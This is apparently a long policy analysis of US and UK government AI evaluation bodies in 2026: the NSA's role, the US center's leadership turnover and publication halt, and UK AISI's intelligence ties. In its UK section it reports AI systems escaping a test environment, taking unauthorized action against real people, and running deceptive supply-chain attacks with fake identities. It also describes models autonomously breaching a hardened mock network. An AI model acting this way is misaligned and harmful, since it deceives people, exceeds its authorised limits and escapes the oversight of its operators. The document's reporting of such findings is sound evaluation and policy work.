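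The following Sunday, 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who had his Senate confirmation hearing in July. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

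That is a strikingly civilian group for an intelligence chief to consult. Trump could have given the work to the commerce secretary, whose department already deals with most of them. VandeHei wrote that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly played a role" in the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. He named no source, but the claim fits the direction of the June order and memorandum. By October an intelligence official was coordinating AI policy, and another was deciding which models needed special handling.

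### How much control the NSA has in practice

In December, VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which goes further than anything in the order. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government has blocked releases despite the ban on licensing, and the ban has only kept it from doing so openly, under rules that a company could read or challenge.

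He also wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause research that could help break encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. He could not establish whether all the companies had paused it.

Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed reports that it had asked companies for such a pause. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because VandeHei attributed the request to "the Trump administration". It may have come from the White House or from Clayton's office after the NSA raised the alarm. But VandeHei also wrote that the NSA itself occasionally slows unreleased models, which is harder to reconcile with the denial. He named none of his sources, and the agency has an obvious reason to play down a power that the order does not give it. Officials have probably delayed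 some models, though outsiders cannot tell how many or who made the decision.

### What the center still leads

According to its official page, the center is still responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations", including tests of whether models can help with hacking or biological and chemical weapons. It also keeps its agreements with developers and its work on foreign models. The joint report on Kimi K3, which covered only hacking, came out seven weeks after Trump signed the order. The NSA leads classified tests of hacking, while nuclear tests still depend on the Energy Department.

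This resembles the division of work that President Biden set up in 2024, when the NSA was also to run the classified hacking tests, but it differs in three ways. Biden made the institute the developers' main contact in government, while Trump's order invites developers to engage "the Federal Government" without naming an office. Lutnick's 2025 statement still gives the center that role, so the two texts overlap. Biden also required agencies to send the institute their test results within 30 days, and section 3 has no such rule. Finally, nobody had the power to designate a model in 2024, so no agency's test carried more official weight than another's.

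The last change is probably the most important. A developer with a launch date and a limited number of engineers will prioritize the tester whose decision matters. It could give the center the same access as before while assigning its best people to the NSA's questions. The center's tests would then gradually become less informative, even if nobody decided to weaken them. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and in 2026 the companies took their concerns about encryption to the center as well as to the NSA.

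Classified and unclassified work may also be less separate than the center's page suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reported in May that the center was already forming an interagency task force to conduct classified evaluations. This may have been TRAINS, which the center had led since 2024, or a new group. In either case, the center's staff may be taking part in classified tests that they do not lead. But the article still described the civilian side as sidelined by an evaluation system that the intelligence agencies led and that did not need a signed order to operate.

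In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, apparently with exceptions for Chinese models. This made unclassified American tests less useful, because their results became nearly as hard for the public to see as those of classified tests.

### The arguments for and against NSA leadership

The obvious argument for giving the NSA this job is its expertise. Daniel Remler of CNAS, who criticized the decision, accepted that the agency has the technical capacity. Its staff break into well-defended foreign networks, so they are well placed to judge whether a model that can break into a mock network would be useful against a real one.

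The NSA also has a good reason for keeping the benchmark secret. The best questions involve flaws that nobody has written about. Each flaw is a way into somebody's computers until the owner patches it, and a leak would give attackers a set of them. The NSA already has the buildings, clearances and habits needed to protect this material, whereas the center would have to borrow them.

The NSA also has more influence with the president. When the center finds something alarming, it can only tell the commerce secretary, whereas the NSA's superior leads the president's task force on AI. That influence matters because officials had spent the spring arguing about whether to oversee AI companies at all, and a few phone calls were enough to stop the first signing. If VandeHei's reporting is correct, the government has held back models it considered dangerous, and a civilian office with no legal powers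 probably could not have achieved that.

Critics do not usually object to the NSA's involvement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the main complaint, which is that the same agency sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors. The NSA director shares the job of setting the standard with the Treasury and CISA, so the two roles are slightly more separate than the complaint suggests, but neither the Treasury nor CISA is likely to overrule the NSA on a technical question about hacking.

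The main risk is that the benchmark has a fault nobody notices, rather than that the NSA would cheat. If it relied too much on attacks against Windows networks, for example, a model that was excellent at attacking phones would fall below the threshold, and everyone involved would be reassured. An academic or a rival company would eventually notice such a fault in an open benchmark, but a secret one depends on the people who built it to find what they missed.

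Sanders also pointed out that because the process is classified, the government can keep the threshold fixed, raise it, or switch between the two approaches without telling anyone. If the threshold stays fixed, more models will pass it as the technology spreads. If it rises, only the most capable models of the day will count, and abilities that were alarming in 2026 will become ordinary. Sanders noted that testers often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. The need to protect a list of flaws therefore does not justify hiding everything else.

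A commentator in the collection of reactions *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* complained that most employees of AI companies have no clearance, so the researchers training a model will not know whether the order applies to it. The same commentator asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. In the same collection, Neil Chilson, who was otherwise ambivalent, welcomed the shorter window because it gives companies more certainty. The order is aimed more at finding flaws that the model can exploit and warning the people who can patch them. Thirty days is long enough to do that for some flaws, though it does seem short for making the model itself safer.

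Early access to models creates a conflict within the NSA's mission. The agency protects American systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, sometimes through flaws that their owners don't know about. Unlike a civilian body, it therefore has a reason to withhold some flaws. In a month with an unreleased model, its staff could find new flaws in both American and foreign systems. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate repairs, but nothing in section 3 obliges the NSA to report what it finds. An existing interagency process decides, largely in secret, whether to disclose such flaws or keep them.

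Remler objected that an intelligence agency's approval may not reassure allies who are deciding whether to use American technology. He also found it a "mystery" that the center was not at least a co-lead, given its experience. A German company might accept a NIST evaluation as a technical judgment, but it would have good reason to be warier of a model that the NSA had examined for a month.

Most of these arguments are compatible with a different division of the work. The NSA's expertise and secrets are good reasons for it to build and run the classified tests, but they do not explain why Commerce is missing from the list of those consulted on each designation. The center employs some of the government's best specialists in language models, and consulting them would have taken little effort. White House officials drafted the order and the NSA's wishes are not on record, so the omission does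 not prove that the NSA wanted Commerce excluded. But if the NSA had been acting as the center's patron, it could easily have asked for Commerce to be added, and there is no sign that it did.

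## Dismissed leaders and the halt to published assessments in 2026

The center went through two directors between April and July 2026, just as Mythos was making the center's work a White House concern. It also lost permission to publish at least some of its assessments. This was when it most needed a security agency to defend it.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run the center. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized where he had worked.

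The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post and who made the decision, but none includes a complaint about his ability.

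Anthropic was out of favor because of its dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, when only about 40 organizations had access. The center still could not have a director who had worked at Anthropic, and no one at the NSA is publicly known to have objected.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV. He therefore probably had contacts in two departments whose help the center needed, but there is no sign that either department proposed him.

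### The May agreements and the missing web page

On 5 May the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently provide models to the center with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the interagency taskforce, TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

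An agency with no agreement of its own with xAI could learn about an unreleased xAI model by sending someone to the center's tests. This is some of the better evidence that the center had something to offer the security agencies. NIST did not disclose which agencies had sent someone, or how often.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three agreements and, Transformer reported, gave no explanation. The removal hid very little, because NIST had already emailed the announcement as a bulletin and the trade press had covered it. Someone may have wanted to stop the center's agreements from looking like settled policy while the White House was arguing about its executive order that month, but this is a guess. There is no report that any of the companies pulled out.

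### The instruction to stop publishing

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

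Cairncross is a White House official and does not run an intelligence agency. The Journal described the executive order as a win for him and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross and Bessent had also clashed with each other over the administration's response to AI. The halt therefore seems to have resulted at least partly from rivalry among senior officials. Neither Gizmodo nor Transformer reported that the NSA had asked for it.

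White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". She did not explain why the center should stop publishing. The Journal expected the center to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

The public knows about the instruction only through unnamed sources, so it is unclear whether it covered every assessment or only those of American models. The word "pause" suggests that it was temporary, but the condition for lifting it was vague. A White House official said on 3 August that the tests under the order were final, but the framework for developers was still unpublished in September, so it is unclear when, or whether, the pause ended.

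### More than 40 evaluations, but few reports

Some coverage of the halt overstated how much the center had published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claimed that the center had published more than 40 evaluations, which served as "a shared public baseline". NIST's May announcement gave that figure for evaluations the center had completed, and some of those were of unreleased models.

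The center had not published the great majority of its 40 or so evaluations before the halt. NIST referred to "more than 40 such evaluations", meaning the testing that the center's agreements with developers make possible. The three reports published before the halt covered only five Chinese models, and even these may not be among the 40, because the center has no known agreements with Chinese developers.

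| Subject | Before the halt | After the halt |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Very little, including early findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with UK AISI (November 2024) | No separate assessment known |
| PRC models | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1; Kimi K2 Thinking; DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2; Kimi K3, with UK AISI; an item on GLM-5.3 |
| Test methods | Work on agent hijacking, among other subjects | Draft guidance on measuring uplift (November 2026) |

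The halt thus took away fewer existing publications than many readers would have assumed. It mainly ended the possibility that the center would start publishing regular assessments of American models, at a time when those models had become good enough at hacking to alarm the Treasury.

CAISI was publishing on Chinese models again within six weeks of the Journal's story, if it had ever stopped.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

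Anthropic launched two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in the same week the Journal reported the halt. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting them and to prevent any foreign national from using them, including those living in the US. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

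Fable had a safeguard meant to stop people from using it to find software flaws for cyberattacks. The government believed the safeguard could be bypassed, and feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could get hold of the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen turned up only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

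Testers could have settled much of this dispute by running Fable, with the bypass, and the best rival models on the same set of known flaws. If Fable had found flaws that the others missed, the government would have had a case for shutting it down. Otherwise, a shutdown would have left attackers about as capable as before.

The center was well placed to run this comparison and may have done something like it. Transformer reported that the center's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall had a briefing on its technical capabilities. But the evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Politico listed seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Bessent, but not Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the order went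 out.

The center's role in the later negotiations is harder to judge. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, and the NSA, Cairncross, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. The center's researchers were probably on those Commerce teams, since Anthropic later said they had tested its safeguards. But Transformer credits Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with pressing Commerce to reopen access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes much of the crisis to personality clashes, which model testing could not have prevented.

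Lutnick lifted the restrictions after about two weeks, according to Mitchell, or nearly three, according to NDTV. He said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested its "prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If that is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because the weakness of the prior safeguards had justified the order. The researchers might, however, have found those safeguards strong in general and still considered this particular bypass serious, or they might have been less enthusiastic than Anthropic's summary suggested. Because no assessment was published, the public could not check, and had to rely on the company under examination for an account of what its examiners had found.

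Transformer reported that the center was also only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the center found. The center may have found nothing new, or it may have reported its findings privately.

### The argument for secrecy

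The halt had a more serious justification than Huston's statement suggests. The center tests American models before release, often without their safeguards. If it reported that one company's unreleased model was far better than any other at attacking software, a foreign intelligence service would know which company to steal from. A report that a safeguard had failed would also help attackers, even without the details, because people try harder to break something once they know it can be broken.

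The executive order's secret threshold for hacking ability was another reason to pause publication. Suppose the center published hacking scores of 30, 45, 60 and 75 for four models, and it leaked that the NSA had designated the last two. Anyone could infer that the threshold lay between 45 and 60 on the center's scale, and each new model would narrow the range. A developer could then aim for a score just below the threshold. The classified benchmark was still unfinished in June, so officials could not yet know which published scores would reveal the threshold, and asking the center to wait was a reasonable precaution.

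Publishing assessments might also make developers less cooperative. Developers voluntarily provide models without safeguards, and a company that expected an embarrassing score to become public might provide a more restricted version or refuse to provide a model.

These are good arguments for delaying reports and leaving things out of them, but much weaker ones for publishing nothing about American models. The center could wait until a developer had fixed a problem, then report that it had tested the model, roughly how well the safeguards held up, and that the company had made changes. It could leave out hacking scores close to the threshold and still report on biology or agent hijacking, which the benchmark does not measure.

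The center's later work also suggests that officials did not consider all such information dangerous. The July report on Kimi K3 from UK AISI and CAISI included hacking results for the strongest American models as a comparison. If officials could approve those results in a report about a Chinese model, it is hard to see why similar results would be too sensitive in a report about an American one.

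A defender of the policy could argue that a report on Kimi K3 gives little away because anyone can download and test it, while an unreleased American model is a real secret. That argument holds before release but is less convincing for a model that millions of people already use.

### What outsiders lost

Developers probably lost the least, since the center could still tell them its findings privately. But they lost an official result to show customers or a skeptical government. This mattered to Anthropic within days. A published finding on Fable's safeguards might not have stopped Lutnick, but it would have forced him to explain why he disagreed with his own department's testers.

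Companies that buy AI were worse off. A bank choosing between two American models has to rely on the developers, private testers and the British institute. The center has published 21 pages on GLM-5.2, but the bank may not plan to use that model.

Researchers mostly lost detail about how the center tests models. They can learn from a draft guide how the center thinks people should run a test, but they would learn more from seeing how it handled a difficult model, and they could find the center's mistakes. Outsiders found plenty to dispute in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had published enough information for them to challenge it.

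In the last week of June, less than three weeks after news of the halt, the House science committee took up a bill to write the center into law. Its members had to judge the center's value when they could no longer read its latest work on American models. They can ask for private briefings, but nobody may quote the results, which makes it hard to win a public argument about funding.

That last problem affects the center most. In Carpenter's history of federal agencies, officials won independence by showing many groups that they could do something valuable. The center can do this with its reports on Chinese models, but the halt hid the results of its most distinctive work, testing American models before their release.

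### Chris Fall's departure

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning, about three months after taking over. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director. Axios quoted a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment was always supposed to be temporary.

In April, the department's spokesman had told Mitchell that Fall would be the "next Director" and would bring the scientific leadership the country needed to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. The later explanation that Fall was a stopgap could still be true, since departments rarely advertise a new director as one. According to the Commerce official, Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had been sworn in only on 30 June, so he must have started looking for a successor almost as soon as he arrived, before the public knew that Fall was leaving.

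Some people concluded that Fall had been forced out. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna first wrote that Fall "resigned", then asked why the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. As evidence of the ousting, he cited a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, published six weeks before Fall left, and a Transformer article that describes Burns's removal but not Fall's.

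The evidence therefore favors a resignation. Fall's office could not publish its main findings and had little say in the government's biggest decision about a model. He might have left for those reasons, under pressure, or because he had agreed to stay for only a few months. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* treated his exit as part of a wider pattern of departures, which fairly describes the instability but does not explain why he left.

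### Who defended the center

Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had called for a stronger center in the week before the Journal's story. This was useful support from a company whose models the center tests, but it came too early to be a protest against the halt.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made the clearest objection. On 26 June Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help later researchers and that the center had become a trusted resource for the leading American developers. The center had also warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. He asked them to let the center continue its work alongside other agencies and publish "to the extent possible".

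Budd wanted the center and the NSA to work together. He called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and "critical" and accepted that adversaries might steal American technology. This was sensible politics, because the administration could restore publication without giving up its new classified program.

But both evaluations Budd cited, of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of earlier DeepSeek models, were about Chinese AI, so an official could satisfy that part of his letter by letting the center keep publishing about China while keeping everything else private. That is roughly what happened. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks after Budd wrote. The letter may have helped, but Lutnick and the White House already had their own reasons to want such reports.

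Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for each of the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of documents about the testing agreements, and the block on publishing assessments. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, since it had stopped reporting those results.

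Khanna used Kimi K3 to present the lack of a permanent director as urgent. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in the center's tests, and in August researchers reported that it had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. Khanna asked how the department would deal with such models while the center had no permanent leader. But the vacancy had not stopped the center's staff from finishing the Kimi K3 assessment within a week of the model's launch, three days after Fall's resignation became public. The lack of a director probably hurts the center more in White House meetings than in testing.

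Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. Neither his letter nor Budd's had the force of a subpoena, and Congress had not given the center a legal basis, so the administration could ignore both letters with few consequences.

### The silence of the security agencies

No security agency is known to have objected to Burns's removal, the halt or the center's small role in the decision on Fable. Budd sent a copy of his letter to General Joshua Rudd, the director of the NSA, which gave Rudd an easy opportunity to say that the agency valued the center's work. Rudd may have done so privately, and NSA staff had regular contact with Commerce through the technical talks about Anthropic's models. But there is no public record that he did, and the decisions went against the center anyway.

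The halt gave the NSA little reason to complain. The center kept testing and other agencies could still see the results, so only the public lost access. The NSA didn't need published reports because it could ask the center directly. Publication might even have inconvenienced the NSA if it helped outsiders work out the secret threshold. The NSA could therefore have stayed quiet in June even if it valued the center highly.

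The loss of two directors is more telling. A partner that depended on the center would have wanted a competent director who was likely to stay, and secrecy would not have prevented it from saying so. Burns had recently worked at the company whose model was causing widespread concern, and that experience would have helped in testing it. The NSA was interested in the model but made no visible effort to keep him. Either the agency did not think the center's leadership mattered much to its own work, or it did not want to use its influence on behalf of someone the White House disliked.

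### Publication and leadership at the end of 2026

The center continued to release work on methods in the autumn. In October, FedScoop reported, Scale published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from its partnership with the center, under Scale's own name. On 24 November the center requested comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). People outside government can therefore still influence how the center tests models, though they rarely learn the results.

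The center's web page that month still highlighted the July assessment of GLM-5.2 among its news. There was no sign that it had begun or resumed a regular series on American models.

In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a new permanent director within weeks. The center's NIST page did not name a director in late November. This is weak evidence of a vacancy, since the page may not list staff.

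Other people had meanwhile taken charge of AI policy. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor as the leaders of the president's new group, which did not include Lutnick or Raman among its leaders. Neither the force nor the center has statutory authority, but the president chose the force's leaders himself and announced them in person.

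## The UK AI Security Institute and its intelligence links

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's civilian AI evaluation body, has closer known ties to an intelligence agency than the US center does. An official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, ran AISI for most of a year, and GCHQ's cybersecurity arm advises on its hacking tests. Yet AISI regularly publishes its findings on American models, while the US center publishes almost nothing about them.

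### From the 2023 taskforce to the institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. That September the taskforce announced an advisory board that included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included AI researchers, such as Paul Christiano, who later joined the US AI Safety Institute.

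The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the official biography of a founding staff member. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and exchange staff.

GCHQ probably took the subject seriously before the institute existed, because its head sat on the advisory board in person, which heads of intelligence services do not often do. Joining an advisory board in itself takes an agency little more effort than joining the US taskforce, TRAINS.

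### What the February 2025 renaming changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In its announcement, the government stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

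Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", as TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reported. Hogarth said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The 2023 advisory board is evidence for Hogarth's claim. Kyle cannot have been entirely right, because his department had just excluded one subject from the institute's work and added another.

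The timing of the name change suggests a political motive. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the US in declining to sign the closing declaration of the AI summit in Paris, and the new name suited the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. There is no sign that GCHQ asked for the change.

The posts that AISI listed on its website up to October 2026 give a fair idea of what it kept:

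| Subject | Since February 2025 | Examples of published work |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | Dropped | None listed |
| Crime | Added | Ways to measure help with fraud; work against AI-generated child abuse images |
| Persuasion and politics | Kept | Experiments on political persuasion; a study of voters who consult chatbots |
| How models treat their users | Kept | Tests of flattery, and of whether systems admit to being AI |
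| Work | Small pilot study | Productivity gains on common office tasks |
| Loss of control | Kept, with much more published | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and hidden abilities |

None of the listed posts from before the renaming was mainly about bias either, so the institute dropped a subject it had published little about.

The institute's largest social study appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far the participants' opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade made a large difference, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An intelligence agency worried about foreign propaganda would also want to know this, so the survival of the persuasion work does not prove that the institute has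 a broad mission. Its research on flattery is harder to explain by intelligence interests.

The institute published one post under the heading "Human Influence" before it was renamed, and four between the renaming and June 2026. It listed no more in the next four months, but that is too short a period to tell whether the work is shrinking.

### Testing models that act on their own

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop. Tests of autonomous models have become a large part of the UK institute's published work, whereas Commerce Secretary Lutnick left them off the US center's list of tasks in 2025. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, which had chosen 60 research projects by February 2026 and had £27 million in funding from the institute and its partners.

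AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, which the institute ran before OpenAI released the model. In a supply-chain attack, a hacker tampers with software that other people install. The testers asked GPT-6 Astra to complete an ordinary cybersecurity evaluation. They used other language models to simulate everything around it, so nothing it did could reach a real target. They also turned off the filters that would normally block an attack.

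In a simulation, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts. The simulation may have looked artificial to the model, so the rate in real use could differ, but an AI developer would still want to know that the newer model did worse.

The institute has also been open about one of its own failures. During a routine cyber test in 2026, its AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute published an incident report, then an account of the security changes it had made, and in October an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. Given its many intelligence contacts, it could easily have withheld all this on security grounds.

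### Two kinds of criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, was disappointed by the renaming. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was concerned that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope and might leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

Kyle's assurance that the work would not change does not resolve this. An employer cannot learn from studies of persuasion and flattery whether a model rejects job applicants because of their names. British regulators enforce discrimination law, but they are not known to have the institute's access to unreleased models. If a bias comes from the model itself, each regulator may examine its effects in one industry while nobody tests for the cause.

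In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned that the government might carry out "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and approve systems before they were ready, particularly for military use. It wanted safety evaluations to be insulated from industry partnerships.

UK AISI has since moved closer to industry. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. It has little choice, because it relies on developers for early access to models. The GPT-6 Astra report is evidence that a partner can still receive an unflattering review. Outsiders cannot check whether the institute left out worse findings, so AI Now's concern remains reasonable.

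### Working with GCHQ and the defense laboratory

GCHQ does roughly the same job as the NSA. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a more public role and advises companies, hospitals and ordinary people on how to protect their computers. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so civilians who work with it are working with an intelligence agency.

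In September 2025 the institute and the NCSC jointly published work on how AI companies could handle reports of weak safeguards by using the methods software companies already use for reports of security flaws. In spring 2026 they wrote together about how defenders could use advanced AI. The NCSC also advises the institute on its mock company networks.

The 2025 announcement named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as another partner. The laboratory is part of the Ministry of Defence and includes Porton Down, where scientists study chemical and biological weapons to help Britain defend against them. These scientists could tell a civilian tester which steps in making a nerve agent are hard. But the laboratory doesn't appear in the institute's list of posts, so the two organisations' joint work may be secret or limited.

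An interim director of the institute also came from GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in October 2025 that Adam Beaumont, the agency's former chief AI officer, had started the month before. His predecessor, Oliver Ilott, had been promoted to run AI policy at the science department, a job that included responsibility for the institute.

Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called the appointment a further step toward security and away from safety. Transformer wrote that the appointment would probably strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies.

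The published work didn't narrow noticeably. The persuasion study, the research on flattery and a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee all came out while Beaumont was in charge. His staff had begun some of this work before he arrived, but he had nearly a year to stop it. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated", which could mean a narrower focus or just more work.

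Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) named Henry de Zoete as his successor. De Zoete was a government adviser and startup founder who had helped set up the institute. UKTN also presented Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, as a newcomer, though he had worked at the institute since it was a taskforce.

Beaumont's return makes his time at the institute look much like a loan. No American security agency is known to have lent the US center anyone so senior. It is not public who proposed him or which body paid his salary, but the apparent loan is stronger evidence of patronage than an agency's name on a membership list.

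### The simulated company called Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest mock network without human help. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately built way in for attackers.

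*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which the company's corporate, management and research systems each had separate accounts and permissions, so that breaking into one would not automatically open the others. The model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for any of the three systems. The testers gave the model only its objective, which was to recover a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password for the research system. This would let it control the Windows machines there.

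| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. This is a small sample, but a model that failed a quarter of the time would have only about a 3% chance of doing so, which suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable in these conditions.

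The conditions helped it, and the institute explained how:

- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected systems without breaking through the outer ones first.
- The network had automatic defenses but no security staff, so nobody could notice an attack and cut it off.
- A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
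- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- The testers had disabled the safeguards that normally limit OpenAI's models.

Because of the router mistake, the test is better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because more computing power or human guidance might take the models further.

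### What the institute held back

The institute first withheld the timing of its test. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, and the institute waited another two weeks. The delay avoided drawing thieves' attention to an unreleased model.

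The institute also seems to have been careful about disclosing the models' methods. In Zorz's account, the models drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography, and built or repaired their own tools. Defenders can learn from this that the models did original research, but it lacks the detail an attacker would need to repeat the break-in. The institute may have given OpenAI and the NCSC more detail, and its advice to the intelligence agencies is not public.

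The institute withheld more in its early reports. In May 2024 it published results for five models but identified them only by color, so readers could not tell which company's model had produced which results. By 2026 it was naming the model and reporting the cost of each break-in.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's December report, shows a bank's security team that a hardened network without people watching it is no longer safe from the best models, and that an attack could cost less than a night in a hotel. According to the abstract, the institute did not test the public version's safeguards for this report, so the team cannot tell from it how well they would stop someone from trying such an attack. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened safeguards for the launch.

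OpenAI's behavior also weakens one argument for secrecy, that companies will stop cooperating with a tester that publishes bad news. The institute reported GPT-6 Astra's misconduct on 28 September. Six weeks later, OpenAI let the institute test its next model before release, with the model's cyber safeguards off. The December results agreed with OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest category of cyber risk, so they were not especially embarrassing. A report that contradicted the company would be a harder test of its willingness to cooperate.

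### Does it have six times the money?

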